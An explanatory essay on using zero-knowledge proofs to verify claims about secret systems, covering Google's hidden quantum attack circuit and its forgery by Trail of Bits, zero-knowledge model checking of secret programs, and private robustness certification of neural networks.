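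That is enough for an attack, because, as Babbush and colleagues note, if 1 per cent of the values are wrong, Shor's algorithm fails at most 1 per cent of the time. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, published by the cryptographic software auditor Symbolic Software, objects that Google had not shown how errors accumulate over 28 additions. The gap is real but probably harmless, since even if every addition made a different 1 per cent of the values wrong, at most about 28 per cent would be wrong by the end, and an attacker whose first attempt failed could run the computation again.

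A safety proof usually has to meet a higher standard. Suppose the developer of the valve controller had used Google's method, with 9,024 random pressure readings. A controller that fully opened the valve on one reading in ten thousand would pass 41 per cent of the time without any cheating. Accidents often come from rare inputs, and an attacker may search for them. The two-line certificate for the valve covers every permitted reading, whereas Google's proof shows only that a hidden circuit passed a particular series of tests.

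The proof did not cover all of the headline claim. Symbolic Software pointed out that nobody could inspect a complete attack circuit, and that the figure of half a million physical qubits assumes low error rates across a machine far larger than any in existence. Groth16 also relies on elliptic curves, and Babbush and colleagues acknowledged the irony that a large enough quantum computer could forge their proof. The proof will therefore stop being reliable evidence for the warning at about the time quantum computers can carry out the attack.

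### The forged proof

Nobody needed a quantum computer to forge it. About two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof of its own that passed Google's verification software and improved on every figure:

| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
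| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Keegan Ryan built his proof by exploiting mistakes he found in the simulator's code, not by discovering a better quantum circuit. The program did not check that its secret input was properly formed, and a malformed input could make it carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. Google presumably left out the check to save time, since every extra instruction makes the run take longer to prove. The simulator also accepted an operation that erases information, which is impossible on a real quantum computer because the gates in these circuits have to be reversible. The program counted none of the 5,980,691 Toffoli gates in Ryan's circuit.

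The forgery still took some ingenuity. Ryan's first working version needed 1,288 qubits, few enough to beat one of Google's circuits but 113 too many to beat the other. He eliminated the excess by combining two published methods for the hardest piece of arithmetic.

A specialist would have known at once that a Toffoli count of zero was wrong. But the same mistake let a forger report any count, including two million, which would have looked like a modest scientific advance. According to Trail of Bits, its proof was cryptographically indistinguishable from one based on a real improvement. Someone could have used a plausible forgery to start a panic in the cryptocurrency markets.

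The forgery exploited mistakes in Google's program and left the mathematics of the zkVM intact. SP1 had correctly proved that the program accepted a hidden input, but acceptance didn't establish what everyone thought it did. A reader who accepted the original proof was in effect trusting Google not to have exploited its own mistakes. Google then corrected the code and reissued the proofs, and the revised entry that Babbush and colleagues posted on 15 April mentions a software bug that had allowed an exploit against the proof's soundness. Trail of Bits agreed that the scientific claims were unaffected.

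It concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but shift it from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. This shift can be worthwhile because many people can inspect a program, while only a few could have vouched for Google's circuit. But the program has to be public. Ryan says he could find the mistakes only because of Google's well-documented simulator. A developer that kept both its system and its checking program secret would have avoided embarrassment, but the mistakes would have remained.

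The upper limits on the resources Google's circuit used also gave Ryan a clue to its design. He didn't know what the circuit did, but he knew how little memory it used. Earlier quantum versions of one standard method had needed an extra 512 qubits to keep the arithmetic reversible, and Google's totals left little room for them. If Google was using that method, it must have found a way around this problem.

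### How the secret came out

On 1 June 2026, 63 days after the whitepaper, the French researcher Schrottenloher published his own circuits in full, along with the code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes two designs that need 1,192 and 1,446 qubits, about 1.5 per cent more than Google's, but by his account use between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. He declined to argue with Google's reasons for secrecy and said only that he was following earlier work in making his results fully reproducible.

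His main improvement is in division. In the arithmetic that these curves use, dividing requires a version of Euclid's algorithm, which shrinks a pair of numbers by repeatedly subtracting, halving and swapping them. A quantum circuit can't just discard the intermediate results, so earlier designs used a lot of scratch memory. Schrottenloher runs the algorithm once, records only its steps as a string of bits, and then replays them on a second pair of numbers to build the answer. This reduces memory use and lets the circuit multiply directly, without a separate division followed by a multiplication.

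He had taken the idea from an earlier paper. Gidney congratulated him the same day and confirmed that Google's circuits used the same key ideas. Four months before the whitepaper, Gidney's team had published a more efficient way to multiply, as part of work on an unrelated quantum algorithm for optimisation. Elliptic-curve circuits consist of the same adders, multipliers and look-up tables as other circuits, so an improvement to one tends to improve them all. Gidney said that keeping one secret therefore means keeping another. The team knew that anyone who read its earlier papers and connected the ideas in them could work out the secret, and it had not expected the secret to last the year.

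A company that has published for years can withhold its latest result, but a competent reader may be able to work it out just by combining the older ones. Better cryptography would not have helped Google with this, since the proof itself did not leak the idea.

Gidney thought the method would have failed even without the earlier papers, and he gave three reasons.

One is the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thought that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. There is some evidence for this. On 30 May the company Eigen Labs opened a public contest, ECDSA.Fail, to find more efficient point-addition circuits, and used Google's verification software to score the entries. More than 100 people contributed. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark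 for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that the best score, which is the number of qubits times the number of Toffoli gates, fell by 86 per cent in about two months. The leading circuit by then needed 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates, for a score less than half of Google's. The contestants did not claim to have formally beaten Google, because the two sets of circuits have different interfaces and count resources differently.

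Google had published the verifier so that people could check that Google was being honest. Contest entrants could also use it to find out, automatically and for free, whether a new idea worked and how much it reduced the resources a circuit needed. Such a scorer is especially useful to AI systems, which can try far more ideas than people. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed circuits for eight tasks, and a separate program verified and scored them. On seven tasks the models cut both qubits and Toffoli gates below the best known figures. On the eighth they found a new design for modular inversion, the kind of division that had used most of the resources in many earlier elliptic-curve circuits.

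Gidney's next objection is that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. He cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework. A researcher who knows a problem has a solution will not give up for fear that it has none. Aaronson had predicted in April that other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed. A commenter on his blog recalled that in 2017 someone announced an attack on a cryptosystem without giving the details, and an outsider reconstructed it within a week.

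The French circuits are weaker evidence for this objection than they look. The key idea was already in print, and Schrottenloher had co-written the design with the previous record for low memory, so he might have reached the same place without Google's announcement, although Google's figures did let him know when he had caught up. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach. It refined a proposal from 2003 to cut the memory to 835 qubits, but needs about two billion Toffoli gates. Its first version was posted within days of the whitepaper, too soon for the announcement to have prompted most of the work.

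The remaining objection is that a zero-knowledge proof hides the solution but reveals who has it. Someone could then beat that person until they reveal the solution, which cryptographers call rubber-hose cryptanalysis. Gidney wrote that if code-breaking quantum computers already existed, it would be idiotic to publish a proof that you alone knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources. He concluded that the method's benefits are negligible and that "we should just publish openly."

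### What two months of secrecy were worth

Gidney wrote on his personal blog about an experiment that Google had recommended to other teams two months earlier. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* (*Scientific American*), judged that the secrecy had backfired. That is fair about the secret itself, but Google had also wanted people to believe its warning without seeing the circuits, and it partly succeeded. While the circuits were still hidden, Symbolic Software advised all its clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography from the start. It reasoned that moving too early would waste some engineering effort, while moving too late could mean losing data and keys for good.

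The firm gave that advice with misgivings. It found Google highly credible but worried that less credible teams might also expect to keep their circuits secret. It also objected that readers without the circuit can only confirm the statement that the prover chose to prove. They can't improve the circuit, refute it or use it to find mistakes in the surrounding argument. Symbolic Software asked for an independent team to reproduce the result, and Schrottenloher did so. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argues that security planners could use the figures with confidence only once the open circuits had appeared. Ivezic runs a consultancy that sells help with the transition, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The evidence for the open circuits also comes from tests, in this case on 10,000 random inputs, and the simulation replaces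 exact steps such as addition with ordinary arithmetic instead of following every gate. Google's proof simulated its circuits operation by operation, but the open circuits have the advantage that anybody can inspect them.

The two months of secrecy themselves seem to have offered little protection. A criminal who had obtained the circuits in April 2026 could not have run them, because the quantum computer they required did not exist. Google plans to complete its own move to post-quantum cryptography in 2029, and Ethereum's developers are aiming for December of that year, according to The Block. The circuits would have had to stay secret for years to keep the attack from criminals until the repairs were done. Trail of Bits added that defenders eventually need the technical details, so a zero-knowledge proof can't replace the publication that normally ends an embargo.

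A two-month delay might be more useful to an AI developer, because a rival with enough computing power could start using a better training method as soon as it learned the details. As with Mythos Preview, the delay would protect the public only if someone used the time to build safeguards.

A safety proof would also attract less of the attention that undermined Google's secrecy. Google proved how good its circuit was, which gave competitors a target and a way to measure their progress. Proving that a valve never opens beyond 80 per cent would not help rivals in this way, because a controller that never opens the valve also satisfies the claim. A developer who proved only such a claim would have less to fear from the Streisand effect or from Dantzig's mistake, at least if the proof did not also state how capable the system was, although the developer's earlier papers could still reveal the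 design.

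## Proving that a secret program meets a public specification

Google's proof covered 9,024 test inputs, but a safety proof has to cover every input. When the program isn't secret, computer scientists already know how to give a stranger such a proof. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee consider an operating system that has to run code from an untrusted source. Its designers publish a safety policy, which might list the parts of memory that outside code may touch. The code's supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the code. The check needs no cryptography or outside authority, and Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that it is quick.

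In proof-carrying code, the host receives both the program and the proof, so neither is secret. Berrang and colleagues want to convince someone who never sees the program that it meets the specification. They publish the specification, the certificate, and a cryptographic commitment to the program instead of the program itself.

### A number that can only go down

The method starts with model checking, which establishes whether a system meets its specification in every possible run. A model checker treats a program as a set of states, each a complete snapshot of the program's memory, and a set of transitions between them. The specification uses temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

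The claim about the valve is an "always" claim, so its certificate only has to show that the program starts in a good state and never moves from a good state to a bad one. An "eventually" claim is harder to prove, because a program can delay a required event forever without entering a bad state.

Suppose a secret program has lost its connection to a server. It retries up to three times, and stops when the server answers or the third retry fails. If the connection drops again later, it starts over. The specification is that the program always eventually stops retrying. The program has four states: Retry 1, Retry 2, Retry 3 and Stopped.

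A ranking function proves this by giving each state a rank, here 3, 2, 1 or 0. Every step out of a retrying state lowers the rank, which is a whole number and can't go below 0, so the program must stop within three steps.

For other specifications, Berrang and colleagues look for program runs that would violate them. They translate the negation of the specification into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that follows a run and marks some of its steps. A run violates the specification if the automaton can mark infinitely many steps in that run.

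In the example, the opposite of the specification is "from some point on, the program retries forever". The automaton begins in an idle mode and can switch at any step to a counting mode. The switch is a guess that the program will retry forever from then on. In counting mode, the automaton marks every step out of a retrying state. If the program stops retrying, the guess was wrong and the automaton has no next move.

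A rank V(s, q) therefore belongs to a program state s together with an automaton mode q. It is an upper limit on the number of marked steps still to come, and it may be infinite for states that the program never reaches. Write S₀ for the states in which the program can start, T for its transitions and Q₀ for the automaton's starting modes. The ranks are a valid certificate if they meet three conditions:

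1. Every run starts with a finite rank. If s is in S₀ and q is in Q₀, then V(s, q) ≠ ∞.
2. A finite rank never rises. If (s, s′) is in T, V(s, q) is finite, and the automaton can move from q to q′ while the program is in s, then V(s, q) ≥ V(s′, q′).
3. A finite rank falls at every marked step. If the automaton also marks that move, then V(s, q) > V(s′, q′).

In the example, the ranks 3, 2, 1 and 0 apply in counting mode, and every state has rank 3 in idle mode.

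Only S₀ and T are secret. The ranks, the automaton and the full list of conceivable states are public. Each condition therefore has the form "if the secret program can do this, then the public ranks must meet this constraint".

### Showing that six steps are missing

The checker can use the public half of each condition to work out which transitions the program must not contain. Four states allow sixteen possible transitions, and six of them would break the rule that ranks fall: Retry 1 to itself, Retry 2 to itself or Retry 1, and Retry 3 to any retrying state. The developer has to show that the program contains none of these six without revealing which of the other ten it contains.

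The explicit-state scheme does this with a polynomial. Number the transitions from 1 (Retry 1 to Retry 1) to 16 (Stopped to Stopped), going through the four destinations of each state in turn. The forbidden ones are then 1, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 11. The developer goes through these steps:

1. Find a polynomial p(x) that equals 1 at the number of every transition the program has, and 0 at the numbers of the others.
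2. Publish a commitment to p.
3. Divide p by (x − 1)(x − 5)(x − 6)(x − 9)(x − 10)(x − 11). This leaves no remainder, because p is zero at all six numbers.
4. Publish a short proof that the division works, which reveals neither p nor the result.

The checker tests the division at a single value of x that nobody knows. A setup stage picks this value at random and publishes its powers in scrambled form. People can use the scrambled powers to evaluate a polynomial at that value and compare products without unscrambling anything. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so a false division would almost certainly fail at a random one. The developer makes a similar commitment to the starting states. The proof consists of two points on an elliptic curve, however many states the program has.

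Anyone who learned the secret value could forge proofs, so the setup is part of the trusted base. Berrang and colleagues assume that the setup is carried out honestly and suggest that several people run it together, each adding a random contribution. The value then stays unknown as long as at least one of them deletes their contribution.

If every state has at least one next step, the ranks fit 315 different sets of transitions, and the proof doesn't help the checker tell which set the program uses. But the program stops within three retries in all 315, so anyone who sees the ranks can work out that limit before checking the proof.

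A developer who wanted to hide the program's actual retry limit could pad the certificate by listing ten retrying states, with ranks from 10 down to 1, even though the program never reaches the last seven. Readers would then learn only that the program stops within ten retries. Padding adds work because the number of conceivable transitions is the square of the number of states, and here it would rise from 16 to 121.

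### Programs written as linear rules

The symbolic scheme of Berrang and colleagues avoids listing the states. It requires a program made of rules about whole-number variables, where every rule is a set of linear inequalities. Let r be the number of retries left and r′ the number left after the next step. A secret rule might be that r drops by at least one, or

r′ − r ≤ −1.

The rank is r itself. A step that broke the ranking condition would leave the rank as high as before or higher, so it would satisfy

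r − r′ ≤ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1 whatever the value of r. This is false, so no step can satisfy both.

By Farkas' lemma, from 1902, this always works. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are non-negative multipliers for which multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives a contradiction of this kind. In the example, both multipliers are 1. In the valve proof, the multipliers were the controller's own weights, so here the developer commits to the multipliers as well as the rules. It then proves in zero knowledge that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the constants add up to −1 or less.

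The cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so −1 is the same as a very large positive number. A dishonest developer could use huge numbers to fake a contradiction, so the developer must also prove that the secret numbers are small. The limit in the tests was 2<sup>32</sup>, while the arithmetic wraps around at a 255-bit number. Some correct programs need multipliers above the limit, and the scheme can't certify these programs.

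Every combination of a rule, an automaton move and a piece of the ranking function needs its own sum, called an obligation, and there can be thousands of them. Proving each one separately would be slow, but they all have the same shape, so Berrang and colleagues combine them into one. They multiply the numbers in each obligation by a different power of a random number t and add the results. If any obligation is false, the total will almost certainly be wrong.

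Each obligation contains a secret rule multiplied by a secret multiplier, so multiplying the folded totals also multiplies each rule by the multipliers from all the other obligations. The developer has to commit to these unwanted cross terms before learning t, and nothing forces it to compute them honestly.

With the powers t<sup>0</sup>, t<sup>1</sup> and t<sup>2</sup>, a cheat could hide an error in the middle obligation. That obligation contributes a term in t<sup>1+1</sup>, and the cross terms between the outer two contribute t<sup>0+2</sup>, which is the same power, so a fake cross term could cancel the error. Berrang and colleagues instead use exponents such as 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12 and 13, in which no number lies halfway between two others, so every obligation has a power of t that no cross term shares.

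Both schemes rely on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge new proofs, as it could forge Google's. But it couldn't recover the secrets from the symbolic scheme's old commitments, because a commitment to one secret looks exactly like a commitment to any other. That suits a developer who wants to keep a design secret for decades.

### How large a program the prototype can handle

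Berrang and colleagues tested both schemes on three programs, using a cloud server with 32 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory. The first program opens an internet connection, the second requests a network address, and the third shares a processor among several tasks. The researchers proved that the first two never wait forever and that every task in the third gets its turn. The table shows some of the results.

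| Program | States | Obligations | Explicit-state scheme: list, prove, check | Symbolic scheme: prove, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, three attempts | about 390 | 260 | 14 s, 2 s, 0.2 s | 1 min, 10 s |
| Address request, short waits | about 3,600 | 2,847 | 31 min, 1 min, 38 s | 25 min, 3 min |
| Address request, long waits | about 2 million | 2,847 | too large | 25 min, 3 min |
| Scheduler, four tasks | about 320 | 13,746 | 1 min, 0.7 s, 0.3 s | 68 min, 8 min |
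| Scheduler, five tasks | about 1,200 | 38,427 | 33 min, 12 s, 3 s | out of memory |

The reported limits within two hours are about 2<sup>12</sup> states (4,096) for the explicit-state scheme and 2<sup>21</sup> (about two million) for the symbolic scheme. The larger figure is the size of the biggest program tested, and the number of states had little effect on the time or memory needed. Lengthening the waits in the address request multiplied the states by more than 500 but left the times unchanged, because the number of obligations stayed the same. The five-task scheduler, with only about 1,200 states, exhausted the server's memory.

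The checking times understate how long the explicit-state scheme takes, because they exclude the time spent listing the forbidden steps, which both parties are supposed to do for themselves. For the five-task scheduler, a checker who didn't rely on the developer's list would spend about half an hour compiling one and then three seconds checking the proof.

### Hiding the certificate too

The connection program shows how much a realistic certificate gives away. It sends a message, waits for an answer and tries again, up to three times in all. It picks each waiting time at random, from at most 63 units the first time, 127 the second and 255 the third. While it waits, its public rank in counting mode is

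513 − 256 × (failed attempts) + (time left to wait).

The rank is infinite for a program still waiting after three failed attempts, so readers learn that the secret program gives up by then. They also learn that no wait exceeds 255 units, but not that the waits get longer, because the same ranks would fit a program that waited up to 255 units every time.

Someone who knew the general form of the program could work out the limit on attempts just from the number of obligations, which was 217 for the version with two attempts, 260 for three and 303 for four.

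Other researchers had already found ways to hide a certificate, though mostly for public programs. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) starts with a logical formula describing a program that runs normally while something still goes wrong. If no combination of true and false values satisfies the formula, this cannot happen.

The certificate is a resolution proof. A typical step derives "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p", and such steps repeat until they reach a contradiction. The derived statements can reveal how the analyst reasoned, which a company that sells code analysis may want to keep secret. Luo and colleagues turn each statement into a polynomial and prove in zero knowledge that every step is valid.

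Their proof reveals how many statements there are and how many terms the longest one has. They could have hidden the length of the longest statement, but that version was too slow for device-driver formulas, which had more than 150,000 variables. Disclosing that length let them handle drivers from the Linux kernel.

*ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extends the approach to formulas that combine true-or-false logic with theories such as arithmetic. Ke, Wei and colleagues (2025) present *ZK-ProVer*, whose proofs don't require the two parties to exchange messages back and forth. They point out that failed checks can also be sensitive, because the evidence that a program is faulty includes an input that makes it fail, which an attacker could use.

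Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh's zkPi (2024) does the same for theorems in Lean. A company could use a tool like this to show that it has a formal proof without releasing it, as OpenAI might have wanted to do while its Yang–Mills proof was private. But zkPi doesn't support quotient types, which Lean's main library uses to construct the real numbers, so it probably couldn't have handled that proof.

None of this work hides the program itself. Luo and colleagues could apply their method to a secret formula, but they leave open how to prove that the formula describes the secret program. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) shows how a dishonest developer could exploit that gap. If nobody else can see the formula, the developer can make one up. For example, adding "x and not x" would leave the formula with no solution, whatever the real design.

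Shen and colleagues study chip designs, where a seller wants to prove that a circuit meets a public specification before the buyer pays to see it. Earlier methods ran tests inside a zkVM, as Google did, but tests can miss a hardware Trojan, a malicious addition that stays dormant until a rare input triggers it.

Their own method feeds the same inputs to the secret circuit and the specification, and proves that no input makes the outputs differ. To stop the seller from inventing the formula that encodes this comparison, they split it into a secret part for the circuit and a public part for the rest, and check constraints on both. The buyer learns the size of the proof and roughly how many gates the circuit has, which the seller may be happy to advertise.

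| Method | Does the checker see the program? | The specification? | The certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necula and Lee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only its length and width |
| Berrang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | Only its approximate size | Yes | Only its size |

As with the valve, the hidden program in a proof may be a toy. In the scheme of Berrang and colleagues, a developer could commit to the polynomial p(x) = 0, which describes a program with no transitions. Such a program can't take a step, so it can't retry forever and would correctly pass every check.

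They stress that the commitment stops a developer from swapping programs before, during or after the proof. This is useful if a trusted inspector has compared the committed program with the running one, or if the developer will open the commitment later. The chip seller opens it once the sale goes through. A developer that never intends to reveal its design would need the inspector.

### The more exact the promise, the more it tells

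A developer can pad or hide a certificate, but the specification has to stay readable so people know what the developer is promising. Even a specification that makes quite ordinary promises could give away the secret system, a problem that Berrang and colleagues left open.

Suppose rivals know that the valve's rule sets the new opening to a times the old opening plus b times the pressure, but don't know the values of a and b. The developer makes two sensible promises to the owner of a pressurised tank: the valve never opens beyond 80 per cent, and the opening never rises by more than 40 percentage points in a second.

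A rival might guess that the developer stated the tightest limits it could. The fastest rise happens when the valve is shut and the pressure is 10, so 10b = 40 and b = 4. If the pressure stays at 10, the opening rises towards 10b/(1 − a). Setting this equal to 80 gives a = ½, so the rival has both weights without breaking any cryptography.

The developer could have prevented this by promising looser limits, such as 90 per cent and 50 points. Many pairs of weights would then have met them, and the tank would have been just as safe provided it could tolerate those limits. But the owner of a tank that fails at 85 per cent needs the tighter promise.

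Publishing an exact specification does no harm when the secret is how a system works rather than what it does. Shen and colleagues tested their method on a circuit for the part of the AES encryption standard that replaces each byte with another according to a published table. The specification reveals everything the circuit does, but its design can still be valuable, because finding the smallest circuit for a given table is believed to be very hard, and researchers keep finding better designs for the AES table. An AI developer that wants to hide its architecture or training method is in a similar position, unless others could infer something about them from the promised behaviour.

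One of the two protocols in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) also hides the specification from the system's owner. A monitor checks the system while it runs and learns only whether it complies. Hiding the specification might suit a regulator who worries that a company would design its product around a known test. It wouldn't suit a developer trying to reassure the public, because the public couldn't read the specification either. Monitoring also covers only what the system has done so far.

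### How far these programs are from an AI system

Berrang and colleagues, partly funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency through its Safeguarded AI programme, mention AI as a promising use for model checking. The programs they tested are far smaller than any modern AI system. Two 16-bit numbers can take 2<sup>32</sup> combinations of values, about 2,000 times the number of states in the largest program they tested, and a large language model works with billions of numbers.

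The symbolic scheme doesn't need to count states, but its rules must be linear. A common type of artificial neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so the rules would have to cover each combination of active and inactive neurons. Twenty neurons could require about a million rules, each with at least one obligation. The prototype ran out of memory at 38,427 obligations. Zero-knowledge proofs about neural networks use other methods.

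A person or another program must also find the ranking function, which the prototype takes as an input. Someone has to write the specification too. "The program always eventually stops retrying" translates easily into temporal logic, but nobody knows how to write "the system never deceives its users" as a formula about the values of its variables.

An AI company could more plausibly use these methods on the conventional software around a model, such as a program that cuts off the model's network access after three forbidden requests. That program would be small, and its specification would be exact. But the company would have little reason to keep the program secret, except to stop people from working out how to get around it.

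## Proving that a neural network with secret weights is robust

A neural network has too many combinations of active and inactive neurons to list, so researchers often settle for calculating limits that its output can't exceed. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) do this for networks whose weights stay secret. Their system, PANDA, proves that small changes to a given input can't change the network's answer.

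This property is called local robustness, and many networks lack it. An attacker can change a picture too slightly for a person to notice and still make the network label it as something else. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) notes that such attacks work on physical objects and against networks whose insides the attacker can't see. Keeping the weights secret therefore doesn't prevent these attacks, and a developer who wants to promise robustness needs a proof.

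A classifier takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes a score for each possible label. It then picks the label with the highest score. Suppose it gives the input x₀ the label c. It is locally robust at x₀ against another label t, within a radius ε, if

f<sub>t</sub>(x) ≤ f<sub>c</sub>(x) for every x in which no number differs from its value in x₀ by more than ε.

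Here f<sub>t</sub> and f<sub>c</sub> are the scores of the two labels. All the pixels may change at once, each by up to ε. The developer proves one such inequality for each wrong label to rule them all out.

### Enclosing a neuron between two lines

PANDA builds on CROWN, a method from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total z through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. CROWN encloses the activation function between two straight lines because they are easy to carry through the rest of the network.

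Take a neuron with one input x between −1 and 1, and let z = 2x + 1. Then z lies between −1 and 3. ReLU gives 0 at the lower end and 3 at the upper end, and the line through those two points is 0.75z + 0.75. ReLU never rises above this line between the two ends. Replacing z with 2x + 1 turns the limit into a statement about the input:

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75(2x + 1) + 0.75 = 1.5x + 1.5.

This is largest at x = 1, so the neuron's output is at most 3.

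For a single neuron the lines are unnecessary, since z is at most 3. They become useful when neurons share an input. Suppose a second neuron has z = 1 − 2x, so its output is also at most 3. Its line is 1.5 − 1.5x, and the two neurons' lines add up to 3 for every x. The lines therefore show that the outputs add up to at most 3, while adding the two maximums gives a bound of 6. The correct maximum is 3, because when one neuron's output is high the other's is low.

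If this sum were the "reject" score for a loan application and the "approve" score were always 4, the lines would prove that no x between −1 and 1 leads to a rejection. The cruder limit of 6 would be too high to prove this.

Each neuron also needs a lower line, because a later layer may give its output a negative weight. The weighted output is then largest when the neuron's output is smallest. For a ReLU neuron whose total z can be positive or negative, CROWN uses either 0 or z as the lower line.

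In a network with many layers, CROWN finds the limits of a layer by working backwards from it. It replaces each activation function with one of its lines and multiplies by the weights of the layer before, until the limits depend only on the input. It has to do this for every layer in turn, because it can't draw the lines for a layer without the range of z there.

The limits CROWN finds always hold in exact arithmetic, but they may be too loose to certify a robust network. Zhong and colleagues accept this because exact verification is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

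### Searching in private and proving the result

CROWN's lines and limits are a proof certificate, and publishing them would reveal a great deal about the weights from which CROWN calculated them. Unlike Berrang and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues hide the certificate along with the secret system:

1. The developer and the checker agree on the input x₀, the radius, the architecture and the claim.
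2. The developer runs CROWN in private and keeps a record of every line, limit and intermediate result.
3. The developer commits to the weights and to this record.
4. The developer proves in zero knowledge that each entry in the record follows from the weights and earlier entries, that the lines enclose the activation functions, and that the final limit is low enough for the claim.

The proof only has to show that the chosen lines are valid, so it doesn't have to repeat the search for good ones, which can take a lot of computation. For ReLU this is easy. The upper line has to meet the function at both ends of the range, and the slope a of the lower line has to satisfy a(a − 1) = 0, so a must be 0 or 1.

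Other activation functions are curves, including two common S-shaped ones, sigmoid and tanh. An upper line has to stay on or above the curve throughout the range. Checking a few sample points wouldn't normally show that, because the curve might rise above the line between them.

Zhong and colleagues get around this with a fact from school calculus. The gap between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the range or at a point where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, one on each side of its middle. So if the line is high enough at both ends and at those two points, it is high enough across the whole range.

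One complication is that a point of equal slope may lie outside the range, where the line is allowed to dip below the curve. If the developer skipped the check in those cases, readers would learn something about the range, which depends on the secret weights. PANDA therefore makes the same four checks for every neuron. For an upper line, the first three require it to be on or above the curve at both ends and at the left-hand point of equal slope. The fourth deals with the right-hand point, z₂. If u is the upper end of the range, then

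(u − z₂) × (height of the line at z₂ − height of the curve at z₂) ≥ 0.

When z₂ is inside the range, the first factor is positive, so the line has to be at least as high as the curve.

For example, suppose the function is tanh and the range is −1.5 to 0.2. CROWN draws the line through the curve's two endpoints, which has a slope of about 0.65. The curve has that slope at −0.68 and 0.68. At −0.68 the line is above the curve. At 0.68 it is below the curve (0.51 versus 0.59), but that point is outside the range, so this doesn't matter. Both factors are then negative, so their product is positive and the line passes. The fourth check would reject some valid lines, but Zhong and colleagues prove that it never rejects one that CROWN chooses.

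### Whole numbers in place of fractions

Networks normally calculate with fractions, while these proofs use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. The developer therefore has to convert the fractions into whole numbers, a step known as quantisation. PANDA multiplies each value by a large scaling factor and rounds the result. With a factor of 1,000, for example, 0.75 becomes 750. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scaling factors, so the developer has to keep dividing the results by the scaling factor.

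Every division needs its own proof. To divide 27 by 10, the developer commits to the answer 2 and the remainder 7, and proves that 27 = 10 × 2 + 7. The developer must also prove that the remainder is between 0 and 9. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could use 27 = 10 × (−5) + 77, which is also true, to turn an upper limit of 2 into one of −5.

A proof about a network contains many checks of this kind. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for proofs that a network computed a particular output. The tool deletes a check only if the remaining ones imply it, and it cut proving time by a third on average. They warn that deleting the wrong check would let a dishonest developer forge proofs. A missing check was one of the mistakes that let Trail of Bits forge Google's proof.

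Rounding also creates a problem that checking the developer's honesty cannot solve. Suppose a neuron's true upper limit is 2.96, which is rounded down to 2.9. The developer has followed the rules, but the neuron's value can exceed 2.9. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that PANDA proves that the rounded numbers satisfy the rounded conditions, but that they have not established that this makes either the rounded network or the original robust.

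Instead, they measured how far PANDA's final limits differed from CROWN's. With 14-bit numbers, the difference was at most 0.3 per cent for ReLU networks, but 6.3 per cent for the largest tanh network. PANDA also accepted every claim they tried, but CROWN had already certified all of those claims. The tests could therefore have shown PANDA rejecting a good claim, but not accepting a bad one.

Azkaban, a system that Das, Ng and others presented in the same year, closes this gap. By Zhong and colleagues' account, it uses an older method called DeepZono, which represents a whole region of inputs as a simple geometric shape and passes it through the network at once. Azkaban also tracks how far rounding could have moved each number, so its final limits provably hold. Zhong and colleagues say that PANDA produces proofs faster and that its proofs are much smaller, and they suggest borrowing Azkaban's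 treatment of rounding. Because a safety guarantee is meant to exclude rare failures, a slower proof that certainly holds seems preferable.

### What PANDA proved, and how fast

Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Most recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Others sort medical queries into high and low risk, distinguish human-written from machine-written text, or choose safe actions for a lunar robot. Each test ran on a single processor core. The last column shows how many claims CROWN could certify, out of 100 tests or slightly fewer.

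| Task | Hidden layers | Activation | Prove | Check | Proof size | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 of 20 neurons | ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 97 |
| Digits | 3 of 1,024 | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 100 |
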